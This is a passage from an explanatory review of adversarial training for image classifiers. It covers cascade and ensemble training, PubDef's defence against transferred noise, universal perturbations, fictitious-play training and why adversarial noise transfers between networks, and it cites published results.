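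Ordinary networks may be the wrong source of training noise if an attacker can use a robust one. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* found that multi-step noise transfers best between networks with the same kind of training. On CIFAR-10, with pixels changing by up to 16 brightness levels, noise from one ordinary 20-layer ResNet reduced another's accuracy to 2.7%. A network trained on its own one-step attacks had 55.8% accuracy on the same noise, but 28.5% on noise from a second network trained on one-step attacks.

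Cascade adversarial training uses this pattern. The developer first trains one network on its own one-step noise, then computes multi-step noise on it at budgets from 1 to 16 levels. A second network trains from scratch on this stored noise and on its own one-step noise. It starts from the same initial weights as the first, because deep networks that start from different weights produce less similar noise. An optional penalty encourages the network to represent an image and its perturbed copy similarly.

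A 110-layer ResNet trained only on its own one-step noise was 9.2% accurate against a multi-step FGSM attack that used the network's own weights and a budget of 4 levels. Ensemble training raised this to 21.1% and cascade training to 33.4%, or 42.5% with the penalty. Clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 93%. But a stronger attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, left only 15 of 100 test images correctly classified at the same budget.

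Athalye and colleagues later reported that the method had 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, or about 4 levels, and noted that PGD training keeps more than 70% at the same budget. They couldn't lower the method's accuracy below 16% because the original tests had already used a strong attack. Multi-step noise from a defended network is therefore a poor substitute for multi-step noise computed on the network itself.

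Cascade training did about as well as ensemble training against transferred noise. The table gives each network's lowest accuracy against multi-step noise from seven source networks, with a budget of 16 levels.

| Training noise | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Own one-step noise | 27.9% | 39.6% |
| Own noise and ordinary sources (ensemble) | 54.7% | 67.7% |
| Own noise and a defended source (cascade) | 56.4% | 63.9% |

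Without the penalty, noise from an ordinary network did the most damage to the cascade-trained network, which had not trained on that kind of source. The ensemble-trained network was most damaged by noise from another ensemble-trained network. The paper therefore suggests combining noise from ordinary and defended networks.

*Hardening Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Cascades* (Vijaykeerthy, Suri and colleagues, 2018) extended the cascade to four stages. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights and adds a new attack, ending with PGD. It perturbs 80% of the images with the new attack and the rest with earlier ones, so that the network stays robust to them. The noise comes from the network itself or from a proxy trained to copy its outputs, so the proxy's noise partly follows changes in the network, unlike noise from a static source. Average robustness rose by 2.65 points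 on CIFAR-10 and 6.2 points on MNIST.

A much larger test mostly confirmed the original observation about matching sources. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, evaluated nine attacks across 181 networks. On CIFAR-10, noise from undefended sources reduced the accuracy of undefended targets by about 49 points more than noise from the best defended source. Against defended targets, defended sources did more damage, but by only about 5 points for the weakest of them. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) partly contradicts this, finding that with a budget of 16, noise from adversarially trained sources did more damage to both defended and undefended targets.

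### PubDef and its game

*PUBDEF* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) takes the use of other networks' noise furthest, training only on clean images and noise from public networks and not on the network's own noise. It is meant to stop attackers who download a public network, compute noise on it and hope that the noise also fools a private target. These attackers can use any public network and any known attack method, but they can't train their own network or send the target enough queries to learn from its outputs.

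Such an attacker has a finite list of options, one for each pair of a source network and an attack method. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore described the problem as a game. In their simplest example, the attacker runs PGD on one of four public networks. The defender also has four networks, each trained against noise from one of the sources, and picks one without knowing the attacker's choice. Both sides may choose at random. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that each side has a best set of probabilities for its choices, and here these give the defender an expected accuracy of 73.0%. The defender's networks do best against the sources they trained on, and the defender often picks one that trained on a different source from the attacker's.

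A defender who can choose any weights does much better by training one network on all four sources. The training objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \sum_i \pi_i\, L\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{adv},i}), y\big)\Big]$$

Here x_adv,i is the image with noise from the *i*-th pair of source and attack, and πᵢ is the probability that the attacker chooses this pair. The noise doesn't depend on θ, so the objective has no inner maximum. No known method efficiently finds the equilibrium of this larger game, so Sitawarin and colleagues first assumed that the attacker chooses all four sources equally often. The resulting network scored between 90.4% and 96.3% against each source.

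Weighting the attacks by how difficult they were for the network during training made little difference on CIFAR-10. Picking one source at random for each batch gave a worst-case accuracy of 88.6%, and the best weighting gave 88.9%. The difference was larger on ImageNet, where accuracy rose from 58.6% with random choice to 63.0% with the best weighting.

### Which sources to train on

Sitawarin and colleagues grouped public networks by training method, which affected the results more than architecture did. The four groups for CIFAR-10 were ordinary training, adversarial training with a per-pixel budget, adversarial training with a budget on the perturbation's overall length, and training for robustness to corruptions. They started with an arbitrary network from the first group and the most robust network from each of the others. After training against these four, they replaced any whose noise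 did less damage than that of another public network in the same group. This led to no replacements for CIFAR-10 and one each for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Those last two datasets had only three groups because the researchers found hardly any public networks trained with a budget on overall length.

The table shows what happened on CIFAR-10 when they left out one of the four sources. Accuracy is for the most damaging transferred attack.

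| Sources used in training | Clean accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| Without the ordinary network | 95.4% | 83.4% |
| Without the per-pixel adversarially trained network | 95.3% | 80.6% |
| Without the overall-length adversarially trained network | 95.0% | 60.1% |
| Without the corruption-trained network | 94.9% | 56.9% |

Each time, the most damaging attack came from the group left out of training. But some groups mattered much more than others. Training on noise from the overall-length network alone gave more than 80% accuracy against noise from the per-pixel group, and training on noise from the corruption-trained network alone gave more than 80% against noise from ordinary networks. The reverse did not hold, and a network trained only on noise from the per-pixel group had little resistance to noise from the overall-length group.

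Covering every group mattered more than the number of sources. Training on 8, 12 or all 24 public networks instead of four raised worst-case accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by about one point each. Choosing four sources without ensuring that they covered every group gave an average of 62.9%, while choosing one at random from each group gave 77.3%. Choosing carefully instead of at random added another 11 points.

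### Four attacks in training, 264 in testing

For the main test, Sitawarin and colleagues ran 11 attack methods on 24 public networks, giving 264 transferred attacks per dataset. PubDef had been trained on PGD noise from only three or four of these networks. The table compares PubDef with the best publicly available network of the same architecture that was trained on its own noise. "Attacked" means accuracy under the most damaging of the 264 attacks.

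| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 attacked | ImageNet clean | ImageNet attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.3% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Own noise | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

On CIFAR-10, PubDef lost only 0.2 points of clean accuracy and scored almost 20 points higher under attack than the network trained on its own noise. Much of this lead comes from PubDef's higher clean accuracy, since a network that misclassifies an image without noise usually misclassifies it under attack too.

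Accuracy on the attacks used in training was 90.3% on CIFAR-10, 52.6% on CIFAR-100 and 70.6% on ImageNet. The lowest accuracy across all 264 attacks was only 1.7, 1.8 and 7.6 points lower, respectively. The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet figures may be slightly too high, because the search for swaps had already compared noise from all the public networks. Attacking four source networks at once, one from each group, was no more effective on CIFAR-10 than attacking the best single source.

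Plain PGD was among the strongest attack methods on all three datasets, even though most of the others were designed to transfer better. This helps explain why training on PGD alone worked so well, but it also means that testing against so many other methods was less demanding than it might seem. The ensemble-trained networks also seemed secure in 2017, until someone developed stronger attacks.

### Are the attacks variations on a few patterns?

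Sitawarin and colleagues suspected that PubDef's resistance extended so far because the 264 perturbations of an image are similar. On CIFAR-10, they found that the cosine similarity between pairs of perturbations averaged 0.23 within the per-pixel group, 0.24 within the overall-length group and 0.17 between the two. The similarity between random patterns of 3,072 numbers would average zero, with a typical deviation of about 0.02, so perturbations from adversarially trained networks share a good deal of structure.

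They also used principal component analysis, which finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in a set of patterns. For three randomly chosen images, about 15 directions accounted for 90% of the variation within each of the two adversarially trained groups. Each group supplied only 44 perturbations per image, from four networks and 11 attack methods, so the perturbations couldn't have varied in more than 44 directions, even though each image contains 3,072 numbers.

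Shared structure doesn't explain the results for ordinary networks. These networks' perturbations had an average similarity to one another of only 0.04, yet PubDef resisted noise from all 12 networks after training on noise from one ordinary network. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge this discrepancy and suggest that the similarity may be low because the group contains more varied networks.

The linear cat classifier suggests how a network can learn to resist transferred noise with so little loss of clean accuracy. A linear source produces the same noise pattern for every picture of a cat. The pattern does no harm if its effects on the 1,000 inputs cancel out in the target's score, which is a single condition on the target's 1,000 weights. Four sources impose four such conditions, which leave the weights almost free to classify clean pictures well. But the worst perturbation for the *new*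 weights still lowers the score by 5 if the weights keep their size. In a real network the noise varies from image to image, so there are many more conditions. PubDef nevertheless has high clean accuracy and, like the linear classifier, no protection against noise aimed at itself, since PGD with enough steps on its own weights reduced its accuracy to 0%.

### What PubDef costs to train

Let T be the time that one epoch of PGD training takes. For *N* epochs, PGD training takes NT, while PubDef takes

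$$16T + 0.2\,NT$$

The first term is the time needed to compute the noise, which the developer does once. With four sources, four versions of the noise per image and ten PGD steps per version, this takes as long as 16 epochs of PGD training. The second term is the time needed for training, which uses one randomly chosen source for each batch. Over 50 epochs, PubDef takes 26T and PGD training takes 50T. By the same formula, the 200 epochs used for CIFAR-10 would take 56T instead of 200T. PubDef saves no time if training lasts 20 epochs or fewer.

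A developer can also reuse the noise, so a second 50-epoch run with different settings would take only 10T. Computing one version of the noise per image instead of four reduces the first term to 4T. This change lowered worst-case accuracy by just 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 points on ImageNet.

### When is it safe to rely on secret weights?

PubDef makes sense only if attackers can't get the weights, so it suits a classifier that runs on its owner's servers rather than one installed on customers' phones or in their cars, where an attacker can extract the weights and run PGD on them. The owner also has to limit queries. Sitawarin and colleagues have in mind tasks such as checking a user's identity or detecting malware, where a single failed attempt may expose the attacker.

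PubDef is vulnerable to attacks that repeatedly query the network. With 1,000 queries, Square, an attack that tries random changes and uses no gradients, reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 8.8% for PubDef and 67.3% for the network trained on its own noise. Adding random noise each time the classifier answers a query makes it harder for an attacker to learn from the answers. With this protection, PubDef scored 79.8% under the same attack and 88.9% on clean images, while the other network scored 78.9% and 85.0%.

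Athalye and colleagues argue that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and the training method and send queries. PubDef's assumptions fall short of this standard because they exclude queries. They also exclude an attacker who trains a private source network, although Sitawarin and colleagues concede that a determined, well-funded attacker could probably do this. Such an attacker could even follow the PubDef recipe, since the sources and the method are public. The cascade experiments give some reason to worry about this, because noise transferred best between networks with the same kind of training.

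Keeping the defence secret also helps a little. Fenaux and colleagues showed in their own game-theoretic model that an attacker can gain from learning whether the target is defended, because the attacker then knows which kind of source to use. But their measurements suggest that a defended network gains only a few points, on average, when the attacker mistakenly picks an undefended source. An undefended network gains far more when the attacker wrongly assumes that it is defended.

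*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) recommends that developers test a defence both on its own and against noise transferred from other defences. The 264 attacks on PubDef included noise from 12 robustly trained public networks, but none from another network trained with the PubDef method.

### Ensembles and filters in 2025 and 2026

In the 2017 method called "ensemble adversarial training", the other networks only supply noise, and the developer deploys a single network. The term now often refers to methods that train several networks together and classify each image by averaging their outputs. Some of these methods compute the noise on the whole group, while others train each network on noise from the rest. In both cases the noise changes as the networks learn, so it is no longer independent of training.

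Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, train three networks on noise computed from their average output. When they update the first network, they give more weight to images on which the other two disagree, because the first then has the deciding vote. The extra weight is

$$e^{\,\mu\,|h_b(\tilde{x}) - h_c(\tilde{x})|}$$

where h_b and h_c are the probabilities that the other two networks give to the correct label of the perturbed image, and μ controls how strongly disagreement counts. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, then with μ = 5 the weight is about 55. If they agree, it is 1.

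On CIFAR-10, the group's accuracy was 51.8% under AutoAttack and 85.7% on clean images. DVERGE, an earlier method that trains each network on noise from the others, scored 44.3% and 85.4%. AutoAttack uses the networks' own weights, so these groups have the white-box robustness that PubDef lacks. But their clean accuracy is about ten points lower than PubDef's and close to that of a single network trained on its own noise.

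*MAPE* (2026) uses noise from other networks to train a separate filter that removes perturbations before the image reaches the classifier. In one test, a filter trained on noise from a ShuffleNet and a ResNet worked in front of a VGG-19 and a vision transformer without further training. A developer could therefore protect an existing classifier without changing its weights. However, Athalye and colleagues point out that if such a filter has usable gradients, an attacker who has the weights of both the filter and the classifier can often defeat it by computing gradients through the two together.

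## Can a fixed set of noise patterns teach a network to ignore new ones?

PubDef trained a network on stored noise from a few public networks. The network then resisted hundreds of transferred attacks that were not used in training, but noise computed on its own weights with PGD still reduced its accuracy to 0%. The linear cat classifier shows how training on a fixed pattern affects resistance to each kind of noise.

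### Cancelling one pattern

A second classifier has weights with the same sign as the cat classifier's in 700 of 1,000 cases. The pattern that most harms this second classifier lowers the cat's score by 2. The cat classifier's weights are *wᵢ*, and the signs of the second classifier's weights are *sᵢ*.

Suppose that training cancels this pattern with the smallest possible change to the weights, measured by the sum of the squared changes. That change moves every weight by the same amount:

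$$w_i' = w_i - 0.04\,s_i$$

The 700 weights whose signs agree shrink from 0.1 to 0.06 in size, and the other 300 grow from 0.1 to 0.14. The pattern now lowers the score by 0.05 × (700 × 0.06 − 300 × 0.14) = 0.05 × (42 − 42) = 0.

No weight has changed sign, so the perturbation that did the most harm before training still does the most harm. It now lowers the score by 0.05 × (42 + 42) = 4.2, compared with 5 before training. If the clean score is still +3, the perturbation lowers it to −1.2, and the classifier still labels the cat a dog.

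Training reduces the effect of noise from a third classifier only if that noise resembles the pattern used in training. Suppose that the third classifier's pattern also lowered the original score by 2, and let *c* be the cosine similarity between the two patterns. After training, the third pattern lowers the score by 2(1 − *c*). If the third classifier agrees with the first on 70% of the weights in each of the two groups, *c* is 0.16 and the score drops by 1.68. If *c* were 0.9, the score would drop by only 0.2.

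Cancelling the classifier's own worst pattern this way would leave it unable to tell cats from dogs. All 1,000 of the pattern's signs match the signs of the weights, so the smallest change that cancels the pattern sets every weight to zero.

### Frozen noise against recomputed noise

Rivas and Frank used their census records to compare frozen noise with noise recomputed for every batch. The frozen set combined the clean records with ten PGD copies of them generated using an undefended model. They attacked each trained model with ten steps of PGD computed from its own weights, changing only six numeric fields such as age and hours worked. They measured ε in standard deviations of each field.

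The table shows balanced accuracy for a network with one hidden layer of 64 units. Balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on everyone else, so guessing gives 50%.

| ε in the test | No defence | Ten frozen copies | Noise recomputed during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 78.27% | 78.61% | 77.53% |
| 0.1 | 73.77% | 34.12% | 76.61% |
| 0.2 | 68.58% | 13.17% | 75.55% |
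| 0.3 | 62.75% | 4.45% | 74.20% |

Training on frozen noise was much worse than no defence. At ε = 0.2, the attack overturned 79% of the correct answers of the network trained on frozen noise, compared with 12% for the undefended network and 2% for the one trained on recomputed noise. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, showed the same order, also at ε = 0.2, scoring 40.38% with frozen noise, 68.82% with no defence and 72.54% with recomputed noise.

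The linear example predicts that frozen noise gives little protection, but it doesn't predict harm. A likely cause of the harm is a form of label leaking, since PGD pushes the records of high earners roughly one way and the other records roughly the opposite way. A network that learns to infer the label from this push must react strongly to small shifts in the six fields, and a new attack can exploit that. Rivas and Frank don't test this explanation, but the network did become more sensitive. A shift of 0.1 lowered its score by 44 points, compared with 4.5 points for the undefended network. The logistic regression has only one weight per field, so it can't easily use both the record and the push, and its clean balanced accuracy fell from 76.45% to 69.56%.

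These results come from one dataset and two small models. Rivas and Frank kept only averages for the frozen runs, so nobody can check how much those runs varied. For the small network, the other two methods varied by less than half a point between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the 62-point gap. A more varied fixed set might still do better than ten copies from one model.

### One pattern for every photograph

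Most research on fixed patterns concerns universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is a single noise pattern that fools a network on most of the images to which it is added. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such patterns as follows:

1. Start with a blank pattern and a set of training images, for instance 10,000.
2. Add the pattern to the first image. If the network's label has already changed, go on to the next image.
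3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change that alters the label and add it to the pattern.
4. Reduce the pattern to fit the budget, and go on to the next image.
5. Repeat the whole pass until the pattern fools the network on a large enough share of the images.

The patterns changed each pixel by at most 10 brightness levels out of 255, yet they changed the predicted label for 78% to 94% of new ImageNet photographs, depending on the network. This share is called the fooling rate.

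Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then tried to remove the weakness through training. They computed ten patterns for the VGG-F network and trained it for five more epochs. Each training image had a 50% chance of receiving one of the ten patterns, chosen at random. They adjusted the pattern's strength for each image to the minimum that fooled the network, because the network overfitted more when every image got the pattern at full strength.

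A new pattern computed on the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7% before retraining. After a second round of retraining, using ten patterns computed on the retrained network, the fooling rate was 80.0%. Further rounds did not improve on the first.

These rates may make the defence look stronger than it is, because *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) later found stronger patterns with a different search. On an Inception v1, the older algorithm's pattern reduced accuracy on new photographs from 69.7% to 40.7%, while the new one reduced it to 19.8%.

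Later researchers reached similar conclusions about the fixed pool. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) wrote in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* that precomputed or slowly collected patterns raise robustness only slightly. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) calls the gains marginal and says this is unsurprising because the patterns are fixed.

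### Why ten patterns are too few

A network has many different universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five for a GoogLeNet by changing the order in which the algorithm went through the images. The patterns looked alike, but the cosine similarity between any two was at most 0.1. In the linear example, after training against one pattern, another pattern with a similarity of 0.1 to it would keep 90% of its original strength.

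The patterns may nevertheless come from a limited set of directions. For many photographs, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest perturbation that changed the label CaffeNet assigned. Each perturbation is perpendicular to the nearby boundary between two labels, so it shows which way that boundary faces. The space of possible images has about 150,000 dimensions, but a much smaller number accounted for most of the perturbation directions. Unrelated directions would have spread over the whole space.

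To test whether these dimensions matter, they made a random pattern using only the 100 most important ones and added it to photographs not used in the analysis. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of them. An ordinary random pattern of the same length fooled it on 10%, and a purpose-built universal perturbation on about 85%. They concluded that the shared dimensions partly explain why universal perturbations exist. However, they measured the boundaries rather than the universal patterns themselves, so the evidence that those patterns lie in this small space is indirect.

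Low similarity between patterns is consistent with this idea. The cosine similarity of two random directions in a 100-dimensional space typically has a magnitude of about 0.1, which is roughly the limit observed for the five GoogLeNet patterns. In 150,000 dimensions, it would be about 0.003. If the harmful patterns occupy about 100 dimensions, a pool of ten patterns can cover at most ten of those dimensions.

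A larger pool is the obvious answer, but each pattern takes a long time to compute. The older algorithm needed 9,856 seconds for the Inception v1 pattern. *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (2019) puts the number needed to avoid overfitting at 100 or more and proposes mixing new patterns from a small computed set *V*. Each mixing step picks a random pattern *v* from *V* and a random number α between 0 and 1, and updates the mixture *m*:

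$$m \leftarrow \alpha\, v + (1-\alpha)\, m$$

Mixing stops when the result is as long as the shortest pattern in *V*. This takes little compute and gives the network more examples to learn from. But a mixture can only combine directions that *V* already contains, so the new examples don't cover any dimension that the original patterns missed.

### Letting the pattern change with the network

Shafahi and colleagues avoided the expensive search by keeping a single pattern and improving it throughout training. Their objective is

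$$\min_\theta \max_{\delta \in S} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

The maximum comes before the average, unlike in the usual min-max objective, so a single δ must maximize the average loss over all *N* images.

For each batch, the method updates the weights once on images with the current pattern added. It then averages the gradient with respect to the pattern over the batch, moves every pixel of the pattern by the full budget in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clips the result. The weights change only slightly from one batch to the next, so the improvements to the pattern accumulate. This takes twice as long as ordinary training. A faster version computes the gradients for the weights and the pattern together and adds almost no time to ordinary training.

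The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Shafahi and colleagues computed the universal patterns on each trained network.

| Training noise | Clean images | New universal pattern | PGD on each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Own one-step noise for each image | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| Own PGD noise for each image | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| One evolving universal pattern | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |

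Updating a single pattern throughout training thus protected the network well against new universal patterns and reduced clean accuracy much less than PGD training did. It protected the network poorly against noise tailored to each image, though better than one-step training did. On ImageNet, the same method raised an AlexNet's accuracy under a new universal pattern from 3.9% to 42.0% and lowered its clean accuracy from 56.4% to 49.5%. The version that needs less computation reached only 28.3% under attack.

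### One evolving pattern or a thousand

A network can overfit to a pattern even while the pattern is changing. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, tested this with stronger attacks. They trained networks on Tiny ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 categories. They then searched for universal patterns within a budget of 20/255, using 2,500 steps and many different settings. Some searches began with random noise, some with a real photograph scaled to fit the budget, and some with patterns that had worked on the network earlier in its training. Others allowed only smooth patterns. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any of these attacks.

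| Training noise | Clean images | Search from random noise | Worst of all searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 3% | 3% |
| One evolving pattern | 46% | 23% | 17% |
| Own multi-step noise for each image | 48% | 33% | 21% |
| 1,000 evolving patterns | 48% | 42% | 39% |

Training on the single evolving pattern did worse than training on noise tailored to each image, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result. The budget was larger and the attacks were stronger, but the training also differed. Metzen and colleagues moved the pattern by 0.01 per step, about an eighth of the budget, whereas Shafahi and colleagues moved it by the full budget and had found that weaker updates gave less robust networks. The comparison may therefore understate how well training on a single pattern can work.

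The overfitting was much clearer with patches, which replaced about 14% of each image instead of adding faint noise to all of it. A network trained against one evolving patch had 41% accuracy when the attacker's search started from random noise but 9% when it started from a piece of a real photograph, so the first test alone would have made the defence look successful.

The method with 1,000 patterns begins by giving each pattern its own step size and a label that it should make the network output, so that the patterns don't all exploit the same weakness. For each training image it draws five patterns, picks the one that causes the highest loss, and improves it with five gradient steps. The network trains on the improved version ξ, and the stored pattern Ξ moves a quarter of the way towards it:

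$$\Xi \leftarrow 0.75\,\Xi + 0.25\,\xi$$

Moving only part of the way keeps the stored pattern from being tailored to a single image. Against patches, this method's worst-case accuracy was 53%, compared with 9% for one evolving patch, and its clean accuracy was 59%, four points above ordinary training. The patches' starting points mattered most. When Metzen and colleagues started the 1,000 patches as random noise instead of pieces of photographs, worst-case accuracy fell to 23%, whereas using one gradient step instead of five lowered it only to 45%. A large number of patterns is therefore not enough by itself, since 1,000 patches that all began as noise left the network vulnerable to attacks with other starting points.

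### Keeping every old pattern

In the second round of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' experiment, the network trained on a new pool of ten patterns. It may have lost some of its resistance to the first pool, which would help explain why the fooling rate rose. Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018), in *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, proposed a method that never discards a pattern. It adapts fictitious play, a 1951 procedure for solving two-player games. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly picks the best reply to the average of the opponent's past moves.

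In the exact version, the attacker looks for a pattern that works against all past classifiers, and the defender trains a new classifier on all past patterns. The defender would have to store every classifier and pick one at random to answer each query. Pérolat and colleagues use a single network instead. In each round, the network trains for several thousand updates on clean images and images with every pattern found so far. The attacker then computes a new universal pattern on the current network and adds it to the collection. The collection takes little storage because each pattern takes no more space than one image.

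The single network has to stand in for all the earlier classifiers, and this affects how much each pattern counts. Let L₀ be the loss on clean images, and let Lᵢ be the average loss over the first *i* datasets, where the first dataset is the clean images and each later one carries one pattern. In round *n*, the network minimises

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=0}^{n} L_i$$

In the third round, with two patterns in the collection, the clean images have 71% of the weight, the first pattern 21% and the second 8%. Old patterns count for more than new ones because more of the earlier classifiers would have trained on them. This helps keep the network from forgetting old patterns, but slows its response to the newest weakness.

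Pérolat and colleagues tested the network after each round on the newest pattern, before using that pattern in training. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16 brightness levels, their method preserved more accuracy than ordinary training or adversarial training on noise tailored to each image. Training on tailored noise gave no protection, which they attribute to the unusually large budget. On CIFAR-100, with a budget of 8, the network was almost as accurate under the newest pattern as on clean images.

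These results look much better than the fixed pool's, and the test is fair in one respect, because the attacker computes each test pattern on the current network. But training and testing used the same kind of search, and the patch results from Metzen and colleagues show how much changing the search can matter. They also warn that a network can overfit to a slowly growing collection of patterns, though they did not test fictitious play.

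### How long old noise stays harmful

Noise tailored to single images can also remain effective after the network's weights change. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, saved copies of a network from the three epochs before the end of adversarial training, computed noise on each copy, and applied it to the final network. For every copy, the ratio between the noise's effects on the two networks was above 0.93, whether measured by errors or by loss. A ratio of 1 would mean an equal effect. Noise from networks trained in the same way from different random starts transferred less well.

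They used this to make training faster. Their method stores each image's perturbation and continues from it in the next epoch, so that one gradient step per epoch adds to the steps from earlier epochs. On CIFAR-10, one step per epoch over ten epochs caused as much loss as 12 steps of PGD from scratch. On MNIST, one step per epoch over 40 epochs matched 35 steps.

Stored noise can become ineffective for two reasons. First, developers usually flip and crop the training images at random, so a perturbation from the previous epoch no longer lines up with the image. Zheng and colleagues record each flip and crop and undo it before storing the noise, which raised accuracy under PGD from 42.6% to 51.0%. Second, the weights change drastically early in training, so noise from the first epochs soon becomes useless. On CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues therefore discard all stored noise every ten epochs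 and start again.

The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with a wide ResNet and a perturbation budget of about 8/255. Every test used 20 steps of PGD, computed with the trained network's own weights.

| Training noise | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, from scratch each epoch | 93.2% | 22.3% | 435 |
| Ten steps, from scratch each epoch | 87.5% | 47.1% | 2,027 |
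| One step, added to stored noise | 85.7% | 51.0% | 134 |
| Ten steps, added to stored noise | 83.8% | 54.3% | 690 |

Reusing noise turned a nearly useless one-step method into one that beat ten-step PGD, but that comparison overstates the time saved. When both methods took ten steps per epoch, the networks that reused noise still trained about three times as fast, so part of the saving must come from something else, probably a shorter training schedule. A longer schedule may also have weakened the ordinary PGD network through robust overfitting. The last two rows give a fairer comparison, in which taking one step instead of ten cut training time fivefold.

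Stored noise works here because it is never more than ten epochs old and the method corrects it in every epoch, whereas the frozen copies of the census records were never corrected. Universal patterns seem to last longer, at least as starting points for an attack. Metzen and colleagues' network was trained on one evolving pattern. Searches that started with random noise or a photograph reduced its accuracy to 23%, but searches that started with an earlier epoch's pattern reduced it to 17%, so the network still had an old weakness that the other searches no longer found.

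## Why does noise made for one network fool another?

Noise made for an earlier version of a network can still fool it because the network's weights change slowly. That doesn't explain why noise made for one network also fools others with different designs and starting weights. The cause matters for adversarial training because it determines which weaknesses a network can lose by training on noise made for other networks.

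### Networks that respond alike

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier. If so, a perturbation only has to point partly in the target's worst direction and be large enough, like the noise from the second classifier that lowered the cat's score by 2 instead of 5. When Goodfellow's group moved an image steadily in the FGSM direction, the wrong answers filled one continuous stretch, unlike the small pockets that Szegedy and colleagues had pictured.

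If this account is right, networks fooled by the same image should often give the same wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST by computing perturbations on a deep maxout network, then giving the perturbed digits to a linear classifier and to an RBF network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern. When the linear classifier and the maxout network both got a digit wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For the RBF and maxout networks, the figure was 54.3%. Picking one of the nine wrong digits at random would produce a match 11% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that linear behaviour doesn't explain every transferred error.

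"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested a group of twelve maxout networks whose outputs were averaged. Noise computed on a single member gave the group an error rate of 87.9%, compared with 91.1% for noise computed on all twelve, even though averaging should cancel weaknesses that only one network has.

Networks can share weaknesses without having similar weights. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers two networks that compute the same function but represent images differently internally. Any change to the pixels harms both equally, because their outputs agree on every input. Making the same change to their internal values usually doesn't harm both equally, because its effect depends on how the two representations line up. In experiments with image classifiers, noise optimised on the pixels likewise transferred, but noise optimised on the internal representations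 did not.

### Patterns that predict the label

The linear account doesn't say why different networks come to respond to the same faint patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that these patterns really do predict the label, although people don't notice them. They define a feature as a function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if

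$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0$$

and robustly useful if it still predicts the label under the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in S}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful but non-robust feature meets only the first condition. Ordinary training does not penalize such features, since they improve accuracy. Different networks therefore learn many of the same ones, so noise that reverses these shared features fools all of those networks.

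Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training a network on nothing but perturbed images with apparently wrong labels:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Perturb each training image slightly until this classifier gives it a chosen label, so that a picture of a dog becomes a "cat".
3. Replace the image's correct label with the chosen one.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on normal images with correct labels.

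With labels chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of normal test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible content would, for example, call normal dogs cats, yet accuracy on normal images was 43.7%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% in the harder version. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in normal images of the chosen class.

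They then trained five architectures on the harder dataset, using perturbations from a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's noise after ordinary training. This supports the link between features and transfer, though five architectures are limited evidence.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that the noise might also contain faint traces of features that people do use. Goh attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of the random-label version's 88% accuracy to such traces. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had designed the harder version, in which the visible features point to the wrong label, to rule this out.

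### Weaknesses of a single network

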